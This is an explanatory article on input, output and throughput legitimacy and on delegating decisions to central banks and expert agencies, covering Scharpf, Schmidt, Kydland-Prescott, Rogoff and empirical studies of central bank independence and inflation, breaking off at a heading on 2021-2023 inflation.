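# Output Legitimacy and the Delegation of Decisions to Expert Bodies and AI Systems

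## What are input and output legitimacy?

Input legitimacy and output legitimacy are two grounds on which a government can claim that people ought to obey its decisions. A decision has input legitimacy insofar as it responds to the expressed preferences of the people it binds, and output legitimacy insofar as it serves their common interest. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf introduced the distinction around 1970, and scholars, especially those who study the European Union, have used it since. The distinction is tested most when somebody proposes to let an unelected body, such as a committee of economists or an AI system, make decisions because it makes them well.

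### What legitimacy is for

Governments tax people and forbid things they want to do, so every government has to get people to comply. It can threaten them, which takes surveillance and punishment, or reward them, which takes money. Scharpf (2013), in *Legitimacy intermediation in the multilevel European polity and its collapse*, argues that a government relying mainly on either would be oppressive and wasteful. Most compliance therefore has to be voluntary, and it is usually habitual. Legitimacy matters when habit fails because a rule goes against someone's interests and she could break it at little risk.

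Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, bases his definition on that case. When people share a belief in their government's legitimacy, they feel obliged to comply even with policies they dislike, and even when they could easily escape the penalty. This obligation matters for those who lose from a policy, because its supporters would comply anyway.

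Legitimacy has a normative and an empirical sense, and arguments about expert rule often switch between them without saying so. In the normative sense, legitimacy is an authority's right to make decisions that people have a duty to respect. In the empirical sense, called perceived legitimacy, it is people's belief that the authority has that right, which researchers can measure in surveys and experiments. Suppose a president wins re-election through fraud that nobody discovers. Most citizens would tell a pollster that she has the right to govern, so her perceived legitimacy is high, even though she has no right to the office on any democratic view.

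Scharpf's own definition falls on both sides of this distinction. He starts with what shared beliefs do for a government, which is a question about perception. But the arguments he then examines are meant to establish a real moral duty to obey, and we can ask whether each one succeeds.

### By the people and for the people

Scharpf (1970) first published the distinction between input and output legitimacy in *Demokratietheorie zwischen Utopie und Anpassung* ("Democratic theory between utopia and adaptation"), a book that grew out of his inaugural lecture in Konstanz the year before. In *Die Euro-Rettung als Demokratieproblem*, Scharpf (2013) recalled noticing, while teaching his first course on democratic theory, that the classic authors worked with two separable dimensions of legitimacy. He took the labels from the American political scientist David Easton, whose theory, current at the time,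 treated politics as a system with inputs and outputs.

*Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) explains input and output legitimacy using Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government of the people, by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy corresponds to government "by the people". Binding decisions should originate in the authentic preferences of the community, and its members owe obedience because the laws are their own, not imposed from outside. Output legitimacy corresponds to government "for the people". Decisions should serve the common interest, and members owe obedience because public power lets them deal with problems they could not solve individually, through markets, or by voluntary cooperation.

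Input legitimacy would ideally rest on unanimous consent, since people cannot complain about what they have agreed to. But people disagree, and a search for consensus may block every effective solution. The usual alternative is majority rule, which needs some reason why the outvoted minority should obey. Scharpf thinks this requires more than people tend to assume, because the majority must in some way count the minority's welfare among its own concerns. That condition excludes hostile majorities and voters who pursue only their own advantage. He thinks it holds only where people share a strong sense of being one community. Public debate might push voters towards the common good, but he doubts that election campaigns are well suited to truth-seeking discussion.

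Output legitimacy requires less common ground than input legitimacy. According to *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the European Union*, Moravcsik and Sangiovanni's commentary on Scharpf's later book, it needs an identifiable group with common interests but not a thick common identity. It is usually presumed to be a weaker foundation that supports less far-reaching decisions. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni question whether majority rule needs a thick common identity, since people might accept it because they hold liberal views about fair procedure or expect concessions to even out over time and across issues. They also question whether common interests are a weaker foundation, since ties of interest may involve larger long-term investments than ties of culture, at least between countries.

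The fears differ as well. The input tradition fears rule by an alien will. The output tradition, which Scharpf traces through Montesquieu and the Federalist Papers, fears that self-interested officials will bend public power to their own ends, and it fears the tyranny of the majority just as much. He names four kinds of institution that protect policy against these dangers:

- dividing powers among several political actors, each of whom answers separately to voters;
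- independent courts, central banks and regulatory agencies, which majorities cannot easily interfere with;
- veto positions, which force political actors to secure one another's agreement;
- a bill of rights, which puts certain individual and group interests out of the government's reach.

Independent expertise is thus one device among several, and the central bank is the standard example. Scharpf (1999) made the distinction famous in *Governing in Europe*, where he used the same point against critics who called the European Union undemocratic simply because it relies on unelected bodies. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni report his argument, from the first chapter, that all advanced democracies delegate with good justification in constitutional adjudication, central banking, criminal prosecution and technical administration.

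Two qualifications limit how far Scharpf's work supports expert rule. First, he also counts elections as an output mechanism. In his 2013 article on the euro, he calls them the most important safeguard of output legitimacy, because voters can remove a failing government long before matters reach a revolution. Second, he treats the independence of agencies as conditional. A law normally fixes their purposes and permitted means, and if they stay in conflict with what political majorities strongly want, legislators can reverse their choices or end their independence through ordinary legislation. He finds that elected institutions tend to dominate in every kind of democratic constitution.

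The two aims of output legitimacy, serving the common interest and preventing abuse of power, are also in tension. Safeguards against abuse usually give more actors a veto, which reduces a government's capacity to solve problems. Scharpf places Britain near one extreme, where governments can act quickly, and Germany near the other, where reform is very hard.

### Who defines the common interest

A claim to output legitimacy depends on some idea of what the common interest is, a point Moravcsik and Sangiovanni make against Scharpf. In his 1999 book, Scharpf comes closest to a definition when he lists minimum expectations: the state should prevent mass unemployment and extreme poverty, and should share benefits and tax burdens fairly. Hardly anyone would object to these, but the list doesn't define a fair share, which becomes a problem when a policy helps some people at the expense of others.

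Steffek (2015), in *The output legitimacy of international organizations and the global public interest*, judges output legitimacy by whether results serve the public interest. He rejects efficiency as the test because an organisation can be highly effective at something that does the public no good. He wants to shield international organisations from powerful factions to some extent, but he sees a risk of what he calls technocratic paternalism. Officials who act on the interests they assume citizens have may never hear the interests citizens would actually voice. This objection does not refute the idea of output legitimacy, but it does mean that a good record on some measure is evidence of output legitimacy only if the measure captures what the governed have reason to want.

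### Salience and substitution

Two further claims of Scharpf's carry much of the later argument about experts.

The need for legitimation rises with what is at stake. A policy that affects life, liberty or property, or that offends deep convictions, needs stronger justification than one that leaves almost everybody slightly better off. Scharpf concludes that legitimacy is relational, so the same institution, with the same credentials, may have enough of it for one decision and too little for another.

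Scharpf's evidence is the history of European integration. For decades hardly anyone worried about a democratic deficit in Brussels, although the institutions there looked nothing like a national democracy. Scharpf suggests this was because European policies did not seem to affect interests that people cared much about politically. Giandomenico Majone, a theorist of the regulatory state, had gone further, arguing that rules promoting economic efficiency harm no significant interest and so do not need to be legitimated through elections. Scharpf finds this easy to refute, since opening state monopolies to competition destroyed hundreds of thousands of jobs. But he grants that member governments broadly supported the policies and that their publics at least tolerated them. Questions about legitimacy grew once the Union expanded into environmental and consumer protection, and later into security,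 employment and social policy.

This is a plausible explanation of one case, but it was fitted after the fact, and Scharpf says only that it "may well have been" so. It is mainly a claim about when people start to demand justification. The corresponding normative claim is that the more a decision takes from someone, the better the reason they are owed.

Scharpf also claims that strong performance in one dimension does not fully make up for a deficit in another. He accepts that there are trade-offs and that constitutions differ in the weight they give to each dimension, but he denies that a democracy could let one lapse and rely only on the other. He presents this as a description of how national democracies understand themselves and does not derive it from a deeper principle, so someone who thinks only results matter could still ask why democracies should continue to understand themselves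 that way.

A decade later, during the euro crisis, Scharpf seemed to move towards that position, writing that on reflection he would give output legitimacy priority. He argued that coercive rule of any kind is justifiable only if it serves the general interest and justice among the governed. In old China, a dynasty that failed this test lost the Mandate of Heaven. Self-government by the people, he added, came later and has more preconditions. But giving output legitimacy priority does not mean it can replace input legitimacy. In the same article, Scharpf objects that the euro rescue imposed heavy sacrifices without input legitimacy, which would be no objection if only results counted.

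### Throughput: the process in between

Easton said little about how a political system turns demands into decisions. Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, placed a third kind of legitimacy there, based on the quality of that process. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) calls it throughput legitimacy and adds government *with* the people, through consultation with organised interests, to Lincoln's government of, by and for the people.

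In the 2013 journal version, Schmidt settles on five criteria for throughput legitimacy. Efficacy means that officials run the process competently. Accountability means that they answer for their decisions to a body that can scrutinise them, such as a parliament. Transparency means that citizens have access to information, which is necessary but not sufficient for accountability. Inclusiveness and openness concern who gets a hearing, such as whether unions and public interest groups have the same access as business. The line between input and throughput is not always sharp. A protest outside a ministry counts as input, while a seat on its consultation committee counts as throughput. Efficacy is also easy to confuse with good results, but a well-run office can carry out a useless policy.

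Schmidt's most important claim is that process affects legitimacy differently from input and output. Input and output can partly offset each other in her account. Good policy may make up for weak participation, and wide participation may legitimate a policy that works badly. But in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, Schmidt (2019) argues that even the best procedure cannot compensate for bad results or for the lack of a say, while a corrupt, biased or incompetent one can discredit both. This is more pessimistic than her 2010 paper, in which she hoped that improvements in all three might reinforce one another.

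Her example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 after charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal damaged trust in how the Commission worked, overshadowed its achievements, notably on EU enlargement, and gave opponents an argument about the democratic deficit. One scandal is weak evidence for a general rule, and the rule as she words it concerns public perceptions. But the rule also has support that does not depend on perceptions, because outsiders learn about results largely from reports that the process itself produces. If they cannot trust the process, they lose much of their evidence about the results.

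Schmidt adds that process matters most for bureaucratic bodies, where elections are remote and nobody can tell for some time whether a policy has worked. Expert agencies usually work under these conditions.

### Closing a hospital

The three tests can give different results, as an invented case shows. A regional health authority plans to close a small town's hospital and move its wards to a larger one forty kilometres away. The authority's doctors expect more patients to survive because specialists will be on duty at all hours. The town's residents object.

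Input legitimacy here depends on whose preferences count. If the region's elected council campaigned on the plan and won, the decision can fairly be said to come from the people. The town's residents might reply that they are the people concerned, and that a region that always outvotes them has never considered their welfare. Their objection puts in doubt whether Scharpf's condition for majority rule is met, even if the vote was conducted properly.

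Output legitimacy depends on the closure's results. If deaths fall across the region and the savings pay for better care, the closure has output legitimacy by the doctors' measure. Even if patients do better on average, elderly patients without a car could be worse off, and women in labour face a longer drive. Whether the closure serves the common interest depends on how much weight those losses carry, and medical expertise alone does not settle that.

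Throughput legitimacy depends on whether the authority published its figures, heard from residents before deciding, and let an independent body check the forecast. A flawless hearing does not make an ambulance arrive sooner or give residents a vote. But if a board member turns out to own a share in the larger hospital, people will doubt the survival forecast, even though it may still be correct, and they will doubt that the council ever had honest advice to vote on.

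If the authority had only merged two hospital laundries, few people outside the laundries would have questioned its right to do so. Many more would question its right to make decisions about an emergency ward, and Scharpf's point about salience fully applies there.

Suppose instead that an appointed medical commission makes the decision without a vote, and survival improves as it predicted. On Schmidt's account, the good result can offset some of the missing participation. On Scharpf's, it can also offset some but not all of it, and the remaining lack of participation affects the residents who lost their hospital without having a say.

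## Why do democracies hand decisions to central banks and expert agencies?

A medical commission that closed a hospital would owe its power to what doctors know. Defenders of independent central banks also appeal to expert knowledge, but they add that officials whom politicians cannot instruct or dismiss can keep promises that politicians would break. People often make both arguments together, although the arguments support different institutions.

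### Knowing more

Alan Blinder's *Is Government Too Political?* (1997) gave the usual defence of central bank independence, the legal and practical protection of a central bank from instructions and dismissals by elected officials. Blinder, a Princeton economist, had been vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, until the year before. He offered three reasons for independence. The first, which he ranked least important, is that trained specialists can probably set interest rates better than amateurs. The second is that the effects take a long time to appear, so the job requires patience. The third is that fighting inflation raises unemployment for a while, well before the benefit arrives, so politicians facing an election are tempted to allow too much inflation.

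Expertise ranks low as a reason partly because experts can give advice without making the decision. According to Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues for this reason that expertise alone does not justify independence. A finance minister could employ the central bank's economists, take their advice and still set the interest rate herself. Van ’t Klooster (2020), in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy*, adds that some delegation, the transfer of decisions to another body on stated terms, is unavoidable because there are too few elected officials to decide everything. But this is only a division of labour, since a minister could take such a decision back whenever she liked.

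A better argument from ability comes from the model in Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2004), where a policy's result depends on effort and talent, and outsiders see only the result. A politician wants a result good enough to get re-elected, while an official wants future employers to think she is able, so every improvement helps her. Where talent varies a lot, a little extra effort hardly changes the politician's chance of re-election, so she makes less effort. This supports letting officials decide technical matters, though it depends on the assumption that officials care about their professional reputation and politicians only about winning.

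American agencies can have expertise without much independence. For most of its history the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, mainly enforced disclosure. Money and Banking argues that this work poses no serious problem of broken promises, and suggests that this helps explain why the commission is much less independent than the Federal Reserve. Congress reviews the commission's budget every year, and by convention its chair resigns when a new president takes office.

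### Why good intentions are not enough

The argument about promises comes from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. The government announces that it will not pay for dams there. But people expect that once houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build, and the army engineers then build the dams. The government makes the best choice at each step given the situation it faces, yet the outcome is worse than if a law had prohibited the houses.

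Patents raise the same problem. Once a product exists, letting everyone copy it would be efficient, but inventors who expected this would invest less in developing new products. Governments therefore fix the length of patents in advance.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if it is the best choice in each period, given past decisions and assuming that later decisions will follow the same principle. They show that consistent policy is generally not the best policy, because what people do today depends partly on what they expect the government to do later. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The best plan made in advance is not the plan a government will want to follow when the time comes.

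The problem Kydland and Prescott describe arises even when policymakers are competent and well-meaning. Milton Friedman had earlier argued for fixed rules because policymakers do not know how strongly or how soon their measures will work, but Kydland and Prescott's argument doesn't depend on such ignorance. The policymaker in their model considers the whole future, but she has no way to make her successors take into account how expectations about their choices affect people now. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where there is no conflict of interest.

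So the argument is stronger than Blinder's second and third reasons, which blame impatient politicians. Patient ones would have the problem too.

### The inflation example in numbers

Firms and workers often agree on wages and prices in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher, employment rises above its usual level for a while. A surprise also reduces the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, reckoned that one extra percentage point would take about $10 billion off a US public debt of roughly $1 trillion. They combined the costs and benefits in a single loss, which the government tries to make as small as possible. With the weight on the cost of inflation set to one, it is

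L = ½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation in per cent, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and b is the value of one percentage point of surprise inflation. The loss is meant to reflect the preferences of a representative citizen, so the government has no selfish aims. Let b = 4.

People's expectations are already fixed when the government acts. A small increase in inflation does π of harm per unit and brings a benefit of 4 per unit, so the government raises inflation until π = 4, whatever people expected. The table shows the loss in each case.

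| | Government delivers 0% | Government delivers 4% |
|---|---|---|
| **People expect 0%** | 0 | −8 |
| **People expect 4%** | 16 | 8 |

In both rows, the government is better off by 8 with 4% inflation than with zero. People can work this out, so they expect 4% and get it. The loss is then 8, with no gain in output or employment because nobody is surprised. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, people would expect zero and the loss would be 0.

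Announcing zero inflation isn't enough. If people believed the announcement, the government could do better by breaking its word and delivering 4%, for a loss of 8 − 16 = −8, so people don't believe it. An honest government can't fix the problem by delivering zero while people still expect 4%, because inflation would then be four points below expectations, and the resulting loss of 16 represents a recession. The government lacks a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because whoever made it cannot easily break it.

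Barro and Gordon also ask whether concern for its reputation could make a government keep its promises. Suppose that after a broken promise people expect 4% inflation for one period and then trust the government again. A government that breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 8 now and loses 8 in the next period. Since the future counts for somewhat less, it is better off cheating. But it can credibly promise slightly positive inflation, because it would gain less by breaking that promise. If the government gives next period's losses a weight of q, the lowest rate it can credibly promise in this example is 4(1 − q)/(1 + q). That is about 0.2% for a patient government with q = 0.9 and 1.3% for one with q = 0.5. Impatience therefore makes the problem worse without being its cause, and a patient government could get most of the benefit without giving up any power. The exact figures depend on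 how long people stay suspicious.

The model shows how the problem could arise but does not measure its size. Barro and Gordon admit that economists had no very convincing account of why inflation is so costly, and Alesina and Tabellini count Blinder among those who doubt that time inconsistency is a major problem in monetary policy. Whether central bank independence lowered inflation is a separate empirical question.

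### Rogoff's conservative central banker

Kydland and Prescott's remedy was a rule. Debelle and Fischer (1994) observe in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* that a rule does not need an independent central bank. A technical institute could apply it, or a computer could if the rule were simple enough.

Nobody can write down in advance what to do in every situation. Friedman wanted the US constitution to fix the growth rate of the money supply. Rogoff (2021), in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, argues that this would have been a mistake, because Friedman did not foresee how changes in payment systems would make the demand for money unstable.

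Kenneth Rogoff had proposed an alternative decades earlier in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985). He showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does and leaving her free to decide. Suppose that, in the example above, she gives the cost of inflation four times its proper weight. She stops at 1% instead of 4% because that is what she wants, so she has no temptation to resist. People expect 1%, and society's loss falls from 8 to 0.5.

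The example leaves out shocks, and without them the best central banker would care only about inflation. When the price of oil jumps, prices rise and employment falls, and a central bank has to choose how much of each to accept. Rogoff's banker fights the inflation harder than society would like, so employment varies more. Rogoff therefore concludes that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight. Debelle and Fischer infer that a central bank can be too independent.

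Later proposals tried to reduce this drawback. One would let the government overrule the bank but attach a penalty to doing so, so that it would overrule only in emergencies. Another would give central bank governors a contract that rewards low inflation. *Optimal Inflation Targets, ‘Conservative’ Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes setting the inflation target below the socially best rate by the amount of the expected bias. In its example, a bank with ordinary preferences and a target of −4% would deliver zero inflation. In the paper's simpler case, where unemployment does not persist, such a target removes the bias without making employment more variable.

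All these proposals assume that the government will not interfere with the arrangement. Referees of Rogoff's paper objected that a government could take away a bank's independence whenever that was convenient. Rogoff replies that independence puts enough obstacles in the government's way to make a difference. If he is right, the bank's protection depends heavily on how hard its founding law is to change.

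### Who sets the goal and who sets the interest rate

Debelle and Fischer distinguish goal independence, a central bank's freedom to choose what monetary policy should achieve, from instrument independence, its freedom to choose how to achieve it, usually by setting interest rates. A bank with only instrument independence gets its goal from its mandate, the statement of goals, powers and limits that a legislature or treaty gives to a delegated body.

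New Zealand's 1989 law is the clearest case of instrument independence without goal independence. The government and the central bank negotiate a target and state it precisely in a contract, and the bank chooses how to meet it. Elected politicians can therefore decide what to promise, but would find it embarrassing to abandon the promise quietly.

Britain made a similar division in 1997, when the new Labour government gave the Bank of England control over interest rates. The government kept the power to define price stability and must state its definition every year. Van 't Klooster calls the Bank an outlier because most central banks interpret their mandates themselves.

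The European Central Bank, which took charge of the euro in 1999, is much further from political control. The Maastricht Treaty made price stability its primary objective but let the bank define that numerically. Its secondary objective is to support the Union's general economic policies, whose aims range from sustainable development to linguistic diversity. No government may instruct the bank. According to *Bank on Democracy* (Berman and McNamara 1999), changing its statutes and mandate requires the unanimous consent of the member states, whereas a simple majority in the German parliament could change the law governing the Bundesbank, Germany's famously independent central bank. Willem Buiter, then a member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, considered the European bank's legal framework flawed and in urgent need of change.

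The unanimity requirement is a good answer to Rogoff's referees, but it also leaves voters almost no way to correct the bank's interpretation of its mandate if they dislike it. The argument from commitment doesn't require this, because a parliament can protect a bank's interest-rate decisions and still set the inflation target itself.

In practice, goals and instruments are harder to separate. After Britain voted to leave the European Union, the pound fell and the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed its target. It chose not to raise interest rates, arguing that doing so would have increased unemployment by 250,000. After German reunification, the Bundesbank did raise rates, and a deep recession followed. Van 't Klooster uses both cases to argue that central bankers make political choices even when they are only supposed to choose the instruments. A numerical target does not specify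 how quickly to bring inflation back down, and that decision depends partly on how much unemployment is worth accepting.

### Would the same argument cover taxes?

While defending the Federal Reserve's independence, Blinder began to worry that his reasons applied just as well to other areas of policy. Tax policy, for example, also needs technical judgement, its effects take years to appear, and the drawbacks of a reform often come before the benefits. Yet Congress sets taxes itself while delegating decisions about interest rates. At first this made him doubt the case for an independent central bank, but he then asked whether unelected experts should make more decisions.

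He sketched an independent tax authority, without necessarily advocating it. The president would appoint its leaders for fixed terms. Congress would set the basic goals, such as whether to tax income or consumption and how to share the burden between rich and poor. Congress could then delegate limited powers to the authority, or have the authority design the whole package and then hold a single vote on it in Congress. Congress had already used the second method to close military bases, after members could not agree on a list.

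Berman and McNamara accept the parallel but draw the opposite conclusion. Health care and pensions are complicated too, and politicians are short-sighted about nearly everything. If these features justified removing a decision from democratic control, little would be left for voters to decide. They argue that anyone unwilling to go that far should support the same democratic control over monetary policy as over everything else.

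This is a strong reply to the arguments from expertise and patience. It is weaker against the argument from commitment, which applies only where people act on expectations that a government would later want to disappoint. Taxes can meet that condition. Kydland and Prescott found that the best tax plan is almost surely time inconsistent as well. A government would like to promise low taxes on factories to encourage investment, then tax them heavily once they are built. Barro and Gordon liken surprise inflation to a sudden tax on capital. So Blinder's extension has more support than he claimed, at least for promises about how the state will treat existing investments.

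Alesina and Tabellini compare monetary and fiscal policy by who gains and who loses. They think that monetary policy has small distributional effects compared with taxes and spending, and that most people agree beforehand that it should control inflation, with some room for stabilising output. Fiscal policy often has to compensate losers, which politicians can do by combining several measures in one deal. In the 2007 journal version, however, they find no general answer on whether redistributive tasks should go to officials, because it depends on how well society can instruct them.

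Blinder saw "a genuine dilemma" in delegating decisions to experts. Interest groups do the most harm where a policy creates identifiable winners and losers, which is a reason to bring in neutral experts, but those decisions also depend most on value judgements. Inflation creates winners and losers too, since it helps debtors at the expense of creditors, so monetary policy differs from tax policy only in degree. Still, a legislature can state an inflation target in one number that most people would accept before knowing how it will affect them. It is hard to imagine a comparable number for a fair tax code.

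Politicians' own interests may explain actual delegation better than any of this does. They like to keep redistribution because it helps them build winning coalitions, as Alesina and Tabellini point out, and they are happier to hand over risky tasks for which someone else can take the blame. Brookings (2016), a Washington think tank, adds that an independent central bank prevents the opposition from stimulating the economy once it takes office. These motives make the existing division of labour weak evidence about where delegation works best, though they don't make it a bad arrangement.

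### Independence without superior knowledge

Suppose an economist replaces the government in the inflation example. She knows exactly how the economy works and wants only what the public wants. If she is free to choose each year, she will choose 4%, and people will expect it. Her knowledge does not reduce the loss of 8, because the model already assumes that the policymaker understands the economy. An official of ordinary ability who was required by law to choose zero inflation would do better.

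Under the commitment argument, then, the body must be one that elected politicians cannot pressure into breaking the promise, but it need not be wiser than they are. Its officials also need their own reason to keep the promise. For Rogoff's banker, that reason is her dislike of inflation, while Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, relies on officials' desire for public and professional esteem.

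A central bank also needs superior knowledge, because it has to judge how an oil shock will affect prices, and poor judgement can put people out of work. But an adviser whom the minister can overrule can supply that knowledge. If a new body forecasts better than a ministry does, the ministry has a good reason to consult it. To argue from commitment that the ministry should not be able to overrule the new body, its supporters would also have to identify a promise that the public needs to rely on and that the ministry would be tempted to break.

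## Have independent central banks and agencies produced better results?

If the commitment argument is right, countries that protect their central banks from politicians should have lower inflation than countries that don't, without giving up jobs or growth. Economists have tested this since the late 1970s. The early results looked decisive. Later researchers found the same pattern in more countries, but they also showed how hard it is to tell whether independence causes it.

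### Scoring a central bank

Researchers usually score a central bank's independence by reading the law that governs it. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published the best-known index in 1992. It grades sixteen features, including how long the governor's term lasts, how the government can dismiss the governor, who makes monetary policy, and on what terms the government may borrow from the bank (Parkin, 2012, *Central Bank Laws and Monetary Policy Outcomes*). The grades are combined into a score between 0 and 1. In the original data, Poland scored 0.10 and Switzerland 0.68.

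Parkin considers the weights reasonable but essentially arbitrary, and very different laws can produce the same score. A bank that must lend freely to the treasury but has a secure governor could score the same as one that may refuse to lend but whose governor the president can dismiss at will.

Davide Romelli's newer index, described in *Reforms in central bank design*, uses 42 questions and adds topics such as the bank's own finances. *Trends in central bank independence* (2024) extends it to 155 countries and the century up to 2023. Because the index follows each country over time, researchers can compare a country before and after a reform. In *Long run inflation*, Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025) count 348 reforms since 1972 that increased independence and 95 that reduced it. The average score of today's rich countries rose from 0.48 in the 1970s to 0.77 in 2018–2023.

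A president may force a governor out after one year even if the law promises her six. Cukierman therefore also measured how often governors change, which ranged from every 13 months in Argentina to every 33 years in Iceland. But turnover is also an imperfect measure of independence. Governors may lose their jobs because inflation is high, and Cukierman found that inflation and turnover each helped to predict the other. A governor may also stay for decades because he always obeys the finance minister.

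### Sixteen countries and a common cause

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen rich countries from 1955 to 1988. It averaged two legal indices into an independence score from 1 to 4 and plotted the score against inflation. Germany and Switzerland, with the top score, averaged about 3% inflation a year. New Zealand, with the lowest score, averaged 7.6%, and Spain, with the next lowest, 8.5%. The correlation across all sixteen countries is about −0.84, and it is still about −0.75 without Germany and Switzerland. The paper found no comparable relation between independence and growth or unemployment, so lower inflation seemed to have no economic downside.

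The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* objects that such samples mix later years with those before the early 1970s, when most of these countries had fixed exchange rates that left their central banks little freedom to set monetary policy. This objection matters little here because Alesina and Summers got similar results for 1973 to 1988 alone.

A more serious objection is that something else may cause both central bank independence and low inflation. Alesina and Summers raised it themselves, suggesting that Germans who remembered hyperinflation may have wanted stable prices and an independent central bank to maintain them.

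Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, proposed a different common cause. Inflation tends to hurt banks, so they lobby against it, and he argued that central banks are most independent where this lobby is strongest. He measured the lobby's strength indirectly, by scoring countries on features that should make the financial sector united and influential, such as whether one firm may both lend and deal in securities, and whether the country is federal. In 17 rich countries between 1950 and 1989, this score predicted both independence and inflation. Once he took it into account, independence no longer predicted inflation. If Posen is right, a government that copies the Bundesbank's law should not expect inflation as low as Germany's unless its banks oppose inflation as effectively as Germany's do.

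*Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (Campillo and Miron, 1997) tested more explanations at once, using average inflation from 1973 to 1994. In 18 rich countries, a central bank score of 0.75 rather than 0.25 on Cukierman's index was associated with about 3.7 percentage points less inflation a year. There was no such relation in the poorer countries. When Campillo and Miron added other characteristics, including openness to trade, government debt, political instability and earlier inflation, the difference among rich countries fell to about 1.7 points, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Openness, debt and earlier inflation predicted inflation much better than central bank independence did, while Posen's factor explained little.

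This test makes an effect of independence hard to detect. With nine explanatory variables and only 18 countries, it could easily miss a real effect. One of the variables is inflation between 1948 and 1972. Germany's central bank was already independent then, so controlling for past inflation removes part of whatever independence had achieved. Campillo and Miron show that the simple correlation can't settle the matter, but they don't show that independence has no effect.

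### Later estimates

Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, combined 59 studies in a meta-regression, a statistical analysis that treats each published estimate as one observation. They found significant publication bias, with results supporting independence more likely to be published, but still found a genuine effect on inflation after correcting for it. The choice of independence index did not explain why the studies' results differed. A meta-analysis can correct for missing studies, but if most of the 59 failed to account for the same common cause of independence and low inflation, the combined estimate does not account for it either.

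Parkin describes a surprisingly stable estimate of the link between central bank independence and inflation. Charles Carlstrom and Timothy Fuerst measured independence with one index for 1955 to 1988 and a quite different one for 1988 to 2000. In both periods, a score ten points higher out of 100 was associated with inflation 0.65 percentage points lower. Parkin, however, thinks the evidence suggests that central banks with an explicit inflation target lower inflation whether or not they are independent. Many countries adopted a target and independence within a few years of each other, so the target may explain some of the reduction attributed to independence.

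Athanasopoulos and colleagues produced the most extensive recent estimate. They compare each country with itself over time, up to 2023, and adjust for worldwide fluctuations. In rich countries, raising the central bank independence score from 0.25 to 0.75 initially reduces inflation by about 1.3 points. About 65% of any change in inflation carries over to the next year, so the eventual reduction is 1.3/(1 − 0.65), or about 3.7 points, most of it within ten years. In developing countries, the eventual reduction is about 10 points.

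But governments choose when to reform, and a government that has just decided to fight inflation may free the central bank and cut its deficit in the same year. Athanasopoulos and colleagues try to get around this by using changes in independence prompted from outside, such as by reforms in neighbouring countries or the conditions of International Monetary Fund loans, and they get similar results. Still, those loans usually require budget cuts too, and neighbours often bring inflation down together, so these outside pressures could reduce inflation even if independence had no effect.

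Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi (2020), in *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation*, used a method designed for cases where past inflation influences reforms and reforms influence later inflation. They did not find strong support for the claim that a long period of independence necessarily lowers inflation. Two careful attempts to isolate the causal effect have therefore reached different results under different assumptions.

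Part of the disagreement may come from measuring independence by laws instead of behaviour. Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues (2024) used governors' biographies, press coverage and expert opinions, and found that appointments have become more political since the 1980s, especially after reforms meant to insulate the bank. A politician who can no longer instruct the governor can still choose an obliging one. Political appointments were associated with worse inflation and less financial stability. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, found that reforms lowered inflation only where politicians faced an intermediate level of constraint. This may be because unconstrained leaders ignore the law and well-constrained ones have less need of it.

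If many central banks are less independent than their laws suggest, measures of independence based on those laws may understate the effects of independence in practice. They would also overstate how much a legislature can achieve by passing a law.

### Pressure from the president

Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, used the daily schedules of US presidents from 1933 to 2016 instead of legal scores, and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Richard Nixon had 160 of them, while Bill Clinton's administration had six.

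Contact alone doesn't prove pressure, since a president may want advice during a recession. Drechsel therefore starts from an episode where the motive is fairly clear. In late 1971, Nixon wanted to be re-elected and pressed the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, for lower interest rates. Drechsel assumes that pressure was the main reason for the surge in contacts at that time. He uses a statistical model to identify similar events, in which contacts rise, interest rates fall and prices go up, and to estimate their effects.

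Drechsel finds that political pressure on the Federal Reserve half as strong as Nixon's, lasting six months, raises the price level by about 7% over the next decade, or roughly 0.7 points of extra inflation a year. Output does not rise and unemployment does not fall, whereas an ordinary cut in interest rates does increase economic activity. Drechsel thinks the difference arises because people can see the pressure and come to expect more inflation.

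The method assumes the direction of the first price change, so the findings are the size and persistence of the rise and the lack of any benefit. The figure has also changed slightly since Drechsel's 2024 version, where it was more than 8%. Most of the pressure he identifies falls in the 1970s, when many other shocks hit the economy, as Handlan (2024) pointed out in discussing that version. Drechsel partly answers this concern. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure in the 1960s gives similar results, and a general inflationary shock in 1971, identified without the data on meetings, raises prices only briefly.

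Drechsel's study is good evidence that political interference does harm, and it doesn't depend on comparing countries such as Germany and Spain. But Nixon was pressing a central bank that was already legally independent, so the benefit Drechsel measures comes from politicians leaving the bank alone in practice.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

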